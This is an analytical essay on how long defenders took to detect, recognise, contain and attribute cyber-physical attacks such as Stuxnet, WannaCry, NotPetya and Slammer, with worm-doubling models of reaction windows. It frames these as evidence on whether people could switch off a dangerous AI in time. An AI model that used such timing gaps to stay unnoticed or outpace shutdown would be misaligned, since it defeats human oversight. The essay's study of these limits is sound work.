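# Detection, Containment and Attribution Times in Cyber-Physical Incidents, and What They Imply for Switching Off AI

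## The incidents and the intervals used to compare them

A cyber-physical incident is a digital intrusion or malware outbreak that disrupts physical equipment or a physical service. Such incidents have damaged centrifuges, cut off electricity, halted production at car factories and forced hospitals to cancel operations. Publicly reported incidents are still uncommon. The *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026) counted 57 worldwide for 2025, down from 76 the year before. OT stands for operational technology, the industry's name for computers that run machinery. The count covers only deliberate attacks on industry, transport and infrastructure, and leaves out hospitals.

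The switch-off assumption is the premise that people could stop a dangerous AI system in time by turning it off. It holds only if somebody notices the trouble, works out what it is and acts while acting still helps. Cyber-physical incidents are among the few cases with publicly recorded dates in which people have had to do all of this against hostile software, so how long the incidents lasted and how long people took to understand them bear on the assumption.

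### How a digital fault becomes a physical one

A control system is the set of computers and controllers that run industrial equipment such as breakers, pumps and centrifuges. Its basic unit is a loop, which the US standards agency NIST describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures something, such as the water level in a tank. A controller compares the measurement with a target and calculates a correction. An actuator (a valve, a motor, a breaker) makes the correction, and the loop starts again, after milliseconds in some processes and minutes in others. A wrong number in a controller can therefore quickly have physical effects, such as opening a breaker and cutting off a town's power.

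Plants that handle dangerous materials often also have a safety instrumented system, which automatically shuts the plant down when readings become dangerous. It typically has its own sensors, logic and actuators so that it still works when the ordinary control system fails, although NIST notes that some modern designs let the two systems communicate.

A worm is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine without human help, so once someone has released it, how fast it spreads doesn't depend on how fast a human attacker can work.

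Ginter and colleagues estimate that attackers interfered with a control system in roughly 30% of past cases where an attack stopped machinery. In another 30% or so, the owners shut the equipment down themselves because they did not trust it to run safely during the attack. In a further 30%, the machinery still worked, but the attack disabled office computers that the factory needed to process orders or print labels. In the remaining 10%, the victim was affected by an attack on a supplier or customer.

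The precautionary shutdowns make it harder to say what "stopping" an attack means, because the defensive measure is itself the physical damage. Stopping is also disruptive, since many industrial processes run continuously. NIST observes that operators plan outages days or weeks ahead and usually cannot accept a reboot as a fix.

### The main incidents

Stuxnet, a worm that became public in 2010, damaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. On 23 December 2015 attackers cut the power to nearly 225,000 customers in western Ukraine, according to *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*, a casebook entry from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Tallinn. A second attack, in December 2016, blacked out part of Kyiv. In 2017 the malware Triton reached the safety instrumented system of a plant in Saudi Arabia, and the plant shut down.

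The record also includes two worms from 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, whose physical effects followed from the loss of ordinary Windows computers. Neither was aimed at industrial machinery. WannaCry reached more than 300,000 machines in 150 countries in May 2017, and Britain's National Health Service turned away patients, including some due for surgery, according to CCDCOE's *WannaCry (2017)*. NotPetya disrupted the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck, among others, the following month. The radiation monitoring system at Chernobyl also went offline, according to CCDCOE's *NotPetya (2017)*.

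Most of the recent cases are criminal, and most reach machinery through office computers. In 2025 an apparent ransomware attack (ransomware is software that locks files until the victim pays) closed the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover's British factories for more than a month. The same year, ransomware at Collins Aerospace, whose check-in software many airports use, delayed and cancelled flights for up to 16 days at some airports. On 29 December 2025 attackers broke into more than 30 Polish wind and solar sites and disabled control equipment. The electricity kept flowing, so Ginter and colleagues class the attack as a near miss and leave it out of their 57.

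### Five intervals, read off one invented timeline

Suppose an intruder enters the control system of a water company at 08:00 on 1 March. At 06:00 on 20 March the pumps stop and a district loses its water. At 08:00 an operator notices the low pressure and suspects a faulty sensor. Engineers replace the sensor, but this does not help. At 08:00 on 22 March they realise that someone outside the company is sending commands. By 20:00 that day they have disconnected the last affected machine.

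At 06:00 on 21 March, a crew gets some water flowing by working the pumps by hand. The company restores normal service at 06:00 on 19 April. A security firm blames a particular group on 20 June, a government blames a foreign state on 20 March of the next year, and prosecutors file charges two years after that.

| Interval | Runs from | Runs to | Invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | start of the intrusion | someone notices that something is wrong | 19 days |
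| Recognition delay | first noticed sign | people understand that it is an attack, and of what kind | 2 days |
| Containment time | recognition | the attack can no longer spread or act | 12 hours |
| Restoration time, partial | disruption | some service returns | 24 hours |
| Restoration time, full | disruption | normal service returns | 30 days |
| Attribution time, private firm | incident | firm names a culprit | 3 months |
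| Attribution time, government | incident | government names a culprit | 12 months |
| Attribution time, court filing | incident | prosecutors name a culprit | 36 months |

The intruder could act for 21 and a half days, and disconnecting machines took up the last twelve hours of that. The other intervals are not consecutive. Some of the water came back a full day before anyone knew there had been an attack. This is possible because a crew can work a pump by hand without knowing why it stopped.

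People often merge detection (noticing that something is wrong) with recognition (knowing what it is). Dragos' *OT Threat Landscape 2026* reports that 30% of the industrial security firm's 2025 investigations began because someone felt that "something seemed wrong", without an alert from any monitoring tool. Dragos' *OT Cybersecurity Lessons Learned from the Frontlines* describes these cases as inconsistent values, hardware failures and other oddities. The owners had detected a problem but could not explain it at first, because nobody had been collecting the data that would have shown the cause. Some of the cases may have been plain breakdowns.

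Victims can also recognize an attack without recognizing what kind it is. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, so victims knew at once that they were under attack. But CCDCOE judges that the demand was most likely a cover and that the purpose was economic damage, so a victim could have mistaken the attack for extortion.

### How investigators date events

Windows programs have a field recording when they were compiled, that is, turned from source code into a file that runs. This is often the easiest date to find and the least reliable, because whoever builds the file can put any value there. Most of the timestamps in an early version of Stuxnet fell around 2001. In *Stuxnet 0.5*, McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues at the security company Symantec set these aside as unreliable and looked for dates outside the file. They found that its servers were registered on 3 November 2005 and that a copy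 was submitted to a public malware-scanning service on 15 November 2007. An absurd timestamp doesn't prove deceit, though. Microsoft's *Why are the module timestamps in Windows 10 so nonsensical?* (2018) explains that the company's own files have carried random-looking values since it changed how it builds Windows.

Infection logs are better evidence. Copies of Stuxnet listed the computers they had passed through, and the security firm Kaspersky used more than 2,000 collected files to put infections in order. According to Kaspersky's *Stuxnet* (2014), the 2009 version infected its first computer within hours of being compiled on 22 June, while the most widespread version, compiled on 1 March 2010, infected its first on 23 March. The logs and the compilation timestamps support each other in these cases. But the infection times depend on the clocks of the infected machines, and the logs come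 only from copies that someone later found and handed over.

Investigators can date the physical effects from records such as a utility's switching records or a hospital's list of cancelled appointments. These are usually the firmest dates in a case, while the date of the intrusion may never be known.

Court documents appear late but can contain dates that only a criminal investigation could supply. In its file on Triton, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) lists US charges against four Russian government employees. But because prosecutors are trying to prove a case against particular people, the conduct they charge may begin later than the operation as a whole. American indictments also commonly give approximate dates, using the phrase "on or about".

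A published start date is therefore often only the earliest trace anyone has found, which usually makes the detection delay a minimum. If the water company's contractor later finds a login from 1 January, the detection delay rises from 19 days to 78 and the other intervals stay the same. Stuxnet's start date could be revised in the same way. McDonald and colleagues write that further versions are known to exist and that nobody has recovered them. A delay counted from a trace of preparation is an exception, because it may be too long. Counting from Stuxnet's server registration in 2005 instead of its upload in 2007 adds two years, and the worm may not have been inside any victim's network for some or all of that time.

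### Which way the record leans

The data leave out undiscovered attacks, so measured average detection delays are too short. Suppose ten intrusions begin on the same day and defenders find eight of them within a year. Any average would omit the two still hidden, which have the longest delays.

The sabotage software fast16 illustrates how long detection can take. Its file timestamps date from 2005. Its name appeared in a leak of US intelligence material in April 2017, and around that time someone uploaded one of its files to a public scanning service, where it drew almost no attention. Researchers at the security company SentinelOne publicly identified it only in April 2026 (The Hacker News, 2026), more than twenty years after it was made if the timestamps are accurate. SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) notes that for many years no headline incident was linked to it. Calculations of average detection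 time therefore omitted it until April 2026.

Nobody knows how many more incidents there are. Ginter and colleagues say their count is certain to be too low, and Peterson (2026), an independent commentator on industrial security, notes that they do not try to estimate the share that stays private. Dragos estimates that fewer than 10% of industrial networks worldwide have meaningful monitoring. On the rest, maintenance staff may log an attack as a bad valve, so the longest detection and recognition delays are missing from the data.

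Some missing cases would have the opposite effect. A company that removes an intruder before anything breaks has little reason to announce it, so the record also lacks many quick successes. For intruders who want to stay hidden, the first effect is probably larger, but nobody has the data to show it.

Victims also disclose selectively. Ginter and colleagues found that 65% of public reports on 2025 incidents did not give enough detail to tell how the attack had impaired operations. Most offered little more than US securities filings require, such as the victim's name, the date and whether the effect was "material". The details a company does disclose are likely to flatter it. If it ignored early warnings, it has a motive to date its first suspicion late, which shortens the reported recognition delay and lengthens the reported detection delay by the same amount. It also has a motive to announce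 that operations have resumed when the first production line restarts, and a reader who takes that for full restoration will underestimate the restoration time. Across incidents, published restoration times are biased the other way, towards long ones, because firms can keep small stoppages quiet.

The incidents compared here are also famous ones, and ordinary industrial incidents look much quicker than Stuxnet. SANS Institute's *New SANS Report Warns of Rising Gap Between Fast Detection and Slow Recovery* (2025) describes a survey of more than 330 industrial security professionals. SANS, a training organisation that ran the survey, reports that respondents detected 49% of incidents within 24 hours and contained more than half within 48 hours, but nearly one in five took over a month to fix. Respondents can only describe incidents they know about, a limitation the survey shares with the other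 evidence. For intrusions of every sort, most of which never affect physical equipment, Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives a median of 14 days before detection in 2025, up from 11.

Famous cases therefore inflate estimates of detection delays, at least where the attacker wanted to stay hidden. They also inflate estimates of restoration times. Most of the incidents Dragos handled in 2025 involved an outage of at least a week, and the longest recovery took about three weeks, but Jaguar Land Rover's factories were shut down for longer than that. A few large cases can also dominate a total. The previous year's edition of the Ginter report led with a 146% rise in the number of affected sites, and Peterson attributes most of that rise to three incidents.

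Attribution times are biased in the opposite direction, which makes their average too short. Governments put effort into naming a culprit when an attack is notorious, and an incident whose culprit nobody names has no attribution time to include in the average. Of the 57 incidents in 2025, Peterson counts 23 as ransomware, 14 as the work of states or political activists, and 20 as "unknown" or "other".

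## How long Stuxnet and later intrusions went unnoticed

Stuxnet's infection logs make it unusually well dated for a hidden attack, but its detection delay is still either about one year or more than five, depending on the start and end dates chosen.

### Stuxnet from 2005 to 2013

The sequence begins with the server registration on 3 November 2005. On 15 November 2007, someone uploaded an early version, now known as Stuxnet 0.5, to a public scanning service, but nobody realised at the time what the file was. McDonald and colleagues later established that its makers had programmed it to stop contacting its servers on 11 January 2009 and to stop spreading on 4 July 2009.

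By July 2009 a newer version was already in circulation. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), Symantec's main study of the worm, reports that this version was completed at 16:31 on 22 June 2009 and infected its first computer at 04:40 the next morning, about 12 hours later if that computer's clock was right. Two more versions, built on 1 March and 14 April 2010, took 22 and 12 days to reach their first computers. The last infection that Symantec counts as a starting point for the worm's spread dates from 13 May 2010.

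Five weeks later, on 17 June 2010, the small Belarusian antivirus company VirusBlokAda reported the worm. Symantec's products began to identify it specifically on 13 July, Microsoft issued a security advisory on 16 July, and the engineering company Siemens said on 19 July that it was investigating reports of malware in its industrial software.

It took longer to work out what the worm was for. Ralph Langner, a German specialist in control-system security, has published a timeline of his analysis. He heard of Stuxnet on 15 July and obtained a copy on 26 August. By 8 September he was telling colleagues that it was a weapon, and on 16 September he wrote publicly that the target appeared to be Iran's nuclear programme, especially the power station at Bushehr. He added the enrichment plant at Natanz as a possible target on 26 September. In mid-November he still thought part of the worm might be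 meant for a turbine at Bushehr.

The recognition delay was 91 days, counted from VirusBlokAda's report to Langner's post about Iran's nuclear programme. Langner needed only three weeks once he had a copy of the worm. Most of the delay came before he began examining it, although Symantec had reported on 6 August that the worm could tamper with industrial controllers.

The 2007 copy, Stuxnet 0.5, was the last to be understood. Symantec announced its discovery in February 2013, and *Symantec discovers 2005 US computer virus attack on Iran nuclear plants* (Arthur, 2013) reported it on the 26th.

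### Which delay to count

These dates give at least five defensible answers to the question of how long Stuxnet went unnoticed.

| Start | End | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| First infection by the 2009 version (23 June 2009) | VirusBlokAda's report (17 June 2010) | 359 days |
| Copy of version 0.5 sent to the scanning service (15 November 2007) | VirusBlokAda's report (17 June 2010) | 2 years 7 months |
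| Server registration (3 November 2005) | VirusBlokAda's report (17 June 2010) | 4 years 7 months |
| Copy of version 0.5 sent to the scanning service (15 November 2007) | News of version 0.5 (26 February 2013) | 5 years 3 months |
| Server registration (3 November 2005) | News of version 0.5 (26 February 2013) | 7 years 3 months |

The 2009 version of Stuxnet went unnoticed for at least 359 days, but that figure excludes version 0.5. The best estimate for the whole operation is probably 2 years and 7 months. Symantec concluded that version 0.5 operated between 2007 and 2009, and found only "indications" of activity as early as 2005.

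The delays that end in 2013 measure how long one file went unrecognised. By then the wider operation had been public knowledge for more than two and a half years. The delay from the March 2010 version's first infection to VirusBlokAda's report was 86 days, much shorter than any in the table.

All of these counts end when somebody noticed the software. The staff at Natanz almost certainly noticed their centrifuges breaking before then, and the detection delay would be shorter if it were counted to that first sign of trouble.

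### What the inspectors could see

Outsiders could see trouble at Natanz too. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks whether countries divert nuclear material to weapons, regularly inspected the plant and reported how many centrifuges were running. The number enriching uranium fell 23%, from 4,920 at the end of May 2009 to 3,772 at the end of January 2010. The IAEA reported the lower number in February 2010, four months before anyone reported a worm.

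The inspectors could count idle centrifuges but could not tell from the count why a machine was idle. Their job was to account for the uranium, and Iran did not have to explain why it had taken equipment out of service. Iran's standard centrifuge, the IR-1, was also an unreliable design that often broke without any sabotage. Poor parts, careless assembly or a decision to rest some machines would also have reduced the number running.

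This changes how the year before June 2010 should be divided. If, for example, Iranian engineers noticed an abnormal number of failures in November 2009, the detection delay for the 2009 version would be about five months, and the recognition delay, up to Langner's post in September 2010, about ten. Iran has not published the real date, but on almost any plausible date, a large part of the delay came after people could see the damage.

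Iran's engineers could stop their own centrifuges at any time, but they seem to have lacked a reason to treat the failures as an attack. An engineer who suspects a bad batch of parts will replace the parts and restart the machines. This complicates the assumption that people can switch off an AI when something goes wrong, because that is usually thought to depend on noticing the trouble quickly.

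### How the worm's spread exposed it

People eventually found Stuxnet because it had infected so many ordinary computers. VirusBlokAda came across it after a customer in Iran complained that computers kept restarting.

Falliere and colleagues reconstructed part of Stuxnet's spread from logs in 3,280 collected copies of the worm. The logs recorded about 12,000 infections, all of which traced back to ten initial infections at five organisations with a presence in Iran. The attackers had targeted these organisations between June 2009 and May 2010, one of them three times. The infected computers were in about 1,800 differently named network domains, so the worm had spread far beyond the five organisations.

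Symantec began monitoring traffic to the worm's servers on 20 July 2010 and by 29 September had counted about 100,000 infected computers. About 60,000 of them were in Iran, and the rest were in more than 150 other countries. Only the 12,000 can be traced from the logs to the ten starting points. Dark Reading's *Stuxnet Iran Attack Launched From 10 Machines* traces all 100,000 to them, which may be correct.

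Both the total and Iran's share of it are probably too low. Symantec could count only computers that contacted the attackers' servers. On 22 August it noticed that new infections in Iran had dropped to zero, and concluded that Iran had most likely blocked connections to those servers. Dark Reading describes this as the start of Iran's containment of the worm. But blocking the connections would have hidden later infections from Symantec, so the drop is poor evidence that the worm had stopped spreading.

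Stuxnet's containment time is unknown. McDonald and colleagues write that the later versions were set to stop infecting computers on 24 June 2012, two years after VirusBlokAda's report. Until then, any copy on an unprotected machine could in principle still spread. Version 0.5 also had a built-in stopping date, but this did not remove its files, and Symantec was still finding a few dormant copies around the world more than two years after that version should have stopped spreading.

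The timing also makes a link between spread and discovery plausible. The March 2010 version accounted for 69% of the infections that Falliere and colleagues studied, and Stuxnet was discovered within three months of that version's release. Each additional infected computer gave someone else a chance to notice a fault, often at a company with no centrifuges and no reason to hide the problem. Version 0.5 spread less aggressively and stayed unrecognised for far longer. The 69% figure is uncertain because Symantec had recovered few copies from 2009 and may have undercounted the infections they caused.

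How long Stuxnet went unnoticed is a poor measure of how well anyone was monitoring the Natanz plant, because antivirus companies would have had much less to find if the attack had stayed inside it.

### How much damage Stuxnet did

The most widely cited estimate, about 1,000 centrifuges, comes from the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that follows nuclear programmes. In December 2010 it concluded that Iran had removed and replaced about that many in late 2009 or early 2010, and that Stuxnet was a plausible cause. This would have been roughly one in nine of the machines then installed at the plant. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, had admitted the previous month that hostile software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges.

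Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, disputed Stuxnet's importance in the *RUSI Journal* in 2013. She argued that the evidence for its effect was circumstantial, and that Iran's enrichment capacity had grown while the worm was supposedly holding it back. In her view, the 2009 version was badly timed and may even have helped Iran by alerting it to weaknesses it could then fix.

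These positions are closer than they look, because Iran could have lost 1,000 centrifuges and still increased its output by running the others better. They differ mainly on how many IR-1 machines would have broken without the worm, and how much faster the programme would have grown. IAEA counts can't settle either question. There is no agreed estimate of version 0.5's effect. McDonald and colleagues call its success unclear, but suspect that it fell short of its goals because its makers (the United States and Israel, by most accounts) later changed their approach.

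The uncertainty about damage also makes it unclear how long the attack went unnoticed. If only some of the centrifuge failures in 2009 were sabotage, nobody can say which one was the first sign of the attack.

### Whether Stuxnet was typical

Stuxnet stayed hidden much longer than the typical intrusion does today. The newest general figure, from Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), is a median dwell time of 14 days for 2025. Fixed Intel, a security news site, defines dwell time as the number of days an attacker is present before being detected. Mandiant counts the days until someone finds evidence of malicious activity, and an unexplained breakdown would not end the count, so its dwell time also includes some of what is here called recognition delay.

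The sample covers the targeted attacks that Mandiant's consultants investigated in 2025, in more than 16 industries, most often high tech and finance. Stuxnet's 359 days are about 25 times the median for these cases, though the comparison is a little unfair to the defenders of 2010 because detection has become much faster since. The median was 146 days in 2015, according to Fixed Intel, and had fallen to 10 by 2023 before rising again.

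Detection by defenders also explains only part of the low median. In the 2025 cases, victims found the evidence themselves 52% of the time, outsiders told them 34% of the time, and the attackers announced themselves in the remaining 14%. In ransomware cases, attackers announced themselves 44% of the time, since they have to make contact to demand a ransom. A short dwell time may therefore only mean that the attackers asked for money quickly.

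Attackers who wanted to stay hidden did so for much longer. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases in which North Koreans had obtained IT jobs at the victim company. Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a concealed access tool, lasted 393 days on average, slightly longer than Stuxnet's minimum. Mandiant adds that organisations commonly keep logs for only 90 days. They may therefore be unable to find out how a year-long intrusion began.

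Mandiant's cases mostly involve ordinary office networks. The newest figures for industrial sites come from the SANS survey of 696 practitioners published in November 2026. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that respondents caught 41% of incidents within 24 hours, down from more than half in each of the two previous years. This was the first slowdown SANS had recorded.

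The evidence for that slowdown is weak. SANS Institute's own figure for 2025 was 49%, just under half. For 2024, SecurityWeek's *Organizations Faster at Detecting OT Incidents, but Response Still Lacking* reports that roughly 60% of respondents could detect a compromise within a day, but that figure reflects how respondents rated their own organisations, not a share of incidents.

That leaves a drop from 49% to 41%, which is based on small numbers. Muncaster (2026), in *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*, reports that the share of organisations with an incident rose from 22% to 34%. If each affected organisation described one incident, the 2025 figure rests on about 73 incidents and the 2026 figure on about 237. An eight-percentage-point difference between samples of that size could easily be chance. The respondents were also not a random sample, and Hinton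 (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, notes that the survey was sponsored by seven vendors, several of which sell tools for monitoring industrial networks.

The survey supports the more modest claim that around half of known industrial incidents take more than a day to detect, and that people still do some of the detecting. According to Hinton, dedicated monitoring systems found 38% of the incidents in the 2026 survey, and human operators noticed 20%. But operators can notice only what shows up on their instruments or affects their machines, and they can misread it, as engineers at the Saudi plant did when Triton first caused a shutdown.

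Operators have nothing to notice when attackers get into an industrial company's network without disturbing anything. The attackers who blacked out part of Ukraine in 2015 had been inside the power companies' networks for months. In May 2023 Microsoft and several governments first publicly described Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that US officials say works for the Chinese state. In February 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI reported signs that the group had kept its access to some victims' networks for at least five years. The victims included energy, water, transport and communications organisations, and the agencies judged that the group was preparing to disrupt physical services in a future crisis or conflict.

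The five-year figure applies to the office networks of some victims, and the agencies gave no average. No publicly known outage has followed, so the Volt Typhoon intrusions do not count as cyber-physical incidents in the sense used here. They are closer to the first 19 days of the invented water company's timeline, before the pumps stopped. The dates are firmer for the public electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. The FBI told the utility about the intrusion in November 2023, and Dragos found that the group had been in its network for more than 300 days.

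Jones (2026) reported in August, in *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure*, that US authorities had disrupted a China-backed operation whose targets included the Department of Energy and power companies. Court records describe the campaign as lasting for years, but the detection delay may have been shorter, since investigators may have watched the hackers for part of that time.

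The sabotage software fast16 went unrecognised for some twenty years, possibly longer than any of these intrusions. SentinelOne dates one fast16 file to 30 August 2005. The Hacker News reports that the software was designed to falsify the results of high-precision calculations. Security companies had access to an uploaded copy long before anyone recognised it, as was the case with Stuxnet 0.5.

There is little doubt that fast16 is real, but much less is known about its use. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, states as fact that someone deployed the software against Iran years before Stuxnet. The technical evidence is more tentative. According to SecurityWeek, SentinelOne's researchers identified three engineering programs that fast16 may have been meant to tamper with, and there are signs that Iran used one of them in nuclear weapons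 research. The researchers had not confirmed which program files fast16 was looking for. Until someone links it to a particular victim and date, the twenty years measure only the age of the file, and the true detection delay could be much shorter.

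## How fast WannaCry and NotPetya spread

Stuxnet and fast16 operated undetected for years, whereas WannaCry and NotPetya were obvious at once from their ransom demands. The damage from these two depended on how many machines they reached before people could respond. A standard equation from epidemiology describes how quickly that number grows.

### What a delay costs

Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, a 2003 study of how to contain worms, use the usual model of an infection that spreads by random contact:

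dI/dt = bI(1 − I/N)

Here t is time, I is the number of infected machines, N is the number of vulnerable machines (infected or not), and dI/dt is the number of new infections per unit of time. The contact rate b is the number of machines that one infected machine infects per unit of time while nearly all the others are still uninfected. The term 1 − I/N is the share of vulnerable machines not yet infected, which shrinks towards zero as the worm spreads.

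Early on, I is tiny compared with N, so the last term is close to 1 and the equation reduces to dI/dt = bI. An outbreak that starts with I₀ machines then grows exponentially, as I = I₀e^(bt). The doubling time d is the time it takes for e^(bt) to reach 2. Setting e^(bd) = 2 and taking logarithms gives bd = ln 2, so

d = ln 2 / b

Now suppose defenders have a way to stop the worm but use it only after a delay T. During the delay the number of infected machines grows by a factor of e^(bT). Substituting b = ln 2 / d turns this into

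2^(T/d)

The factor by which a worm grows during a delay depends only on the ratio of the delay to the doubling time. An hour's delay allows one doubling if the worm doubles hourly, and six if it doubles every ten minutes.

In an invented example, a worm has infected 100 of 100,000 vulnerable machines when someone raises the alarm, and the number infected doubles every ten minutes.

| Delay after the alarm | Infected, by the doubling rule | Infected, by the full equation |
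|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| 30 minutes | 800 | 790 |
| 60 minutes | 6,400 | 6,000 |
| 90 minutes | 51,200 | 33,900 |
| 120 minutes | 409,600 | 80,400 |

The doubling rule works until the worm has infected about a tenth of the vulnerable machines. After that it overestimates infections by a growing margin, and by two hours it gives four times as many infections as there are vulnerable machines. By then, further delay does little more harm because few vulnerable machines remain uninfected.

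The model fits at least one real worm fairly well. Code Red infected almost 360,000 machines in 14 hours in July 2001, with a doubling time of about 37 minutes. The model predicts that infections grow fastest when half the machines are infected, at a rate of bN/4. For Code Red, that is about 1,700 new infections a minute, compared with a recorded peak of about 2,000.

### Slammer, the fastest measured case

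Slammer began spreading slightly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) estimated that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds (±1 second) in the first minute, and that the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Their best data on the early growth came from an otherwise unused network at the University of Wisconsin, which logged all the traffic it received. The logging failed for a while about 2 minutes and 40 seconds into the outbreak, so the later growth is less certain. The worm infected at least 75,000 machines, and the total may be higher because the monitors could not see every infected machine.

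If the number of infected machines doubles every 8.5 seconds, one infected machine becomes about 65,000 after sixteen doublings, which take 2 minutes and 16 seconds. In practice, the worm slowed after about three minutes, largely because its own traffic had clogged the networks it was using.

When infections double every 8.5 seconds, a one-minute delay early in the outbreak multiplies the number of infected machines by about 130. For Code Red, the same delay increases the number by about 2%.

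Many sites were blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, which is quick by ordinary standards. But the blocking relieved congestion without limiting the spread, because the worm had already infected almost every machine it could (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003, *Inside the Slammer Worm*).

Slammer carried no destructive instructions, but the congestion it caused cancelled flights, stopped cash machines and disabled data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington.

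It also reached the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. According to the US nuclear regulator, NRC (2003), the plant's computers began to slow down in the morning. By 4:50 p.m. operators had lost the display of the plant's main safety readings, which stayed down for 4 hours and 50 minutes. By 5:13 p.m. they had also lost the plant process computer, for 6 hours and 9 minutes. The systems that control and protect the reactor kept working. SecurityFocus' *Slammer worm crashed Ohio nuke plant network* (2003) reported that the reactor had been out of service since February 2002 and that the safety display had an analogue backup, which the worm did not affect.

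The display failed about 16 hours after Slammer had spread around the world. So the physical consequences of a very fast worm can arrive slowly, and people at a site may still have time to act after the worldwide outbreak can no longer be stopped. At Davis-Besse, the slow computers gave several hours' warning, though the NRC does not say when staff realised that a worm was the cause. According to CBS News, a plant spokesman publicly confirmed the infection on 20 August, almost seven months after it happened.

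### How quickly and how widely defenders must react

In their quarantine study, Moore and colleagues simulated a worm modelled on Code Red and varied how long defenders took to react. That time included detecting the worm, telling everyone taking part in the defence, and switching the defence on. They counted a defence as completely effective if it kept infections to 1% of vulnerable machines over 24 hours.

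A worm that happens to hit several vulnerable machines in its first minutes gets a head start, so the researchers ran each simulation at least 100 times and judged the defence by the 95th percentile. With no defence, the worm infected an average of 55% of machines within four hours, and 80% at the 95th percentile.

The study compared two defences. Blocking all traffic from machines identified as infected worked only if defenders reacted within 20 minutes. Recognising the worm's own traffic and blocking it from any source gave them two hours, because one sighting was enough to block every later copy. Against a worm ten times as aggressive, defenders had to react within 3 minutes using the first method, or 18 minutes using the second, to keep infections down to 10%. Against a worm a hundred times as aggressive, even the second method left them about 2 minutes. These results fit the doubling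 rule, under which the time defenders have to react shrinks in proportion to the doubling time.

These limits all assume that every network takes part, but Moore and colleagues also tested partial participation. With a two-hour reaction time and filters around 75% of customer networks, the Code Red-like worm still infected more than a quarter of vulnerable machines. Filters at the 40 largest internet providers kept infections below 5%. But against the worm ten times as aggressive, even filters at the 100 largest providers could not keep infections below 18%, however fast they reacted. Those providers covered 99.7% of the paths between networks, and the worm spread through the remaining 0.3%.

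Moore and colleagues concluded that a defence would have to act automatically, within minutes, on nearly all internet paths. The exact limits apply to the internet of 2001 and to a simulated worm that, on the study's settings, doubled about every 14 minutes, faster than the real Code Red. A slower worm would give defenders longer. The need for wide coverage depends less on the worm's speed, because reacting sooner does not stop a worm from spreading along unblocked paths.

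### WannaCry across the internet

WannaCry's first known infection was at 07:44 UTC on 12 May 2017, apparently in Asia. Other traces give slightly different starting times. Lee, Mercer and colleagues at Cisco found that at 07:24 computers began looking up an internet address used by the worm, and that these lookups peaked nearly ten hours later.

Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher in Britain, writes in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017) that he saw nothing significant when he checked a national platform for sharing threat reports at around 10 a.m. (09:00 UTC), more than an hour after the worm began spreading. When he came home from lunch at about 2:30 p.m. (13:30 UTC), the platform was flooded with posts about infected hospital systems across the country. At 15:03 UTC, 7 hours and 19 minutes after the first known infection, he registered the address and unknowingly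 triggered the worm's kill switch, a mechanism that makes running software stop.

Nobody knows exactly how many machines WannaCry infected. Kaspersky counted attacks on its own customers, as Information Security Buzz reported. Most other estimates use data from the server that infected machines contacted after Hutchins registered its address. Hutchins gave his figures in MalwareTech's *Note on WannaCrypt Infection Count Accuracy* (2017), and his employer, Kryptos Logic, analysed the same server's data in *WannaCry*.

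| Estimate | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 45,000 | Kaspersky customers attacked | Leaves out everyone else |
| 200,000 | Contacts with the server by about 15 May | Misses machines in some company networks |
| 416,989 | Contacts by 19 May, without web browsers (MalwareTech) | One machine can make several contacts |
| 727,000 | Internet addresses seen over two weeks (Kryptos Logic) | Many machines can share an address, and one machine can use several |
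| 2 to 3 million | Machines reached after the kill switch and not disrupted (Kryptos Logic) | Depends on guesses about how often people restart computers |

The live public graph showed a higher number than the 416,989 because the story was in the news and thousands of curious people clicked on links to the address. Kryptos Logic also gives a headline figure of 14 to 16 million, but that includes repeated infections of the same machines.

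For physical disruption, the most relevant number is how many machines WannaCry locked before the kill switch took effect. Kryptos Logic puts this at "a few hundred thousand", which fits CCDCOE's figure of more than 300,000. *NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study by Steinberg, Stepan and Neary (2021), gives WannaCry a top speed of 10,000 computers an hour, which would make at most about 73,000 by 15:03. Either the worm spread faster than that at its peak, or it locked fewer machines than Kryptos Logic estimates.

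The published counts allow only a crude estimate of the doubling time. Growing from one machine to 200,000 takes between 17 and 18 doublings. Over 7 hours and 19 minutes, that is one doubling about every 25 minutes. If the true total was 73,000, the doubling time is about 27 minutes, so the disagreement over the total hardly matters. The larger uncertainty is how many machines the attackers infected at the start. If they infected many, the worm doubled more slowly.

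If infections doubled every 25 minutes, their number would have grown about 13-fold in the hour and a half between Hutchins returning home and registering the address. That estimate is probably too high, because the worm may have been running short of vulnerable machines by then.

### NotPetya inside one network

NotPetya appeared in Ukraine on 27 June 2017. Andy Greenberg's *The Untold Story of NotPetya, the Most Devastating Cyberattack in History* (WIRED, 2018) gives two timings from ISSP, a Ukrainian security company that was monitoring its clients' networks. The worm brought down the network of a large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds and fully infected part of a major transit hub in 16 seconds. ISSP gave no machine counts for either network, so the timings cannot be converted into doubling times.

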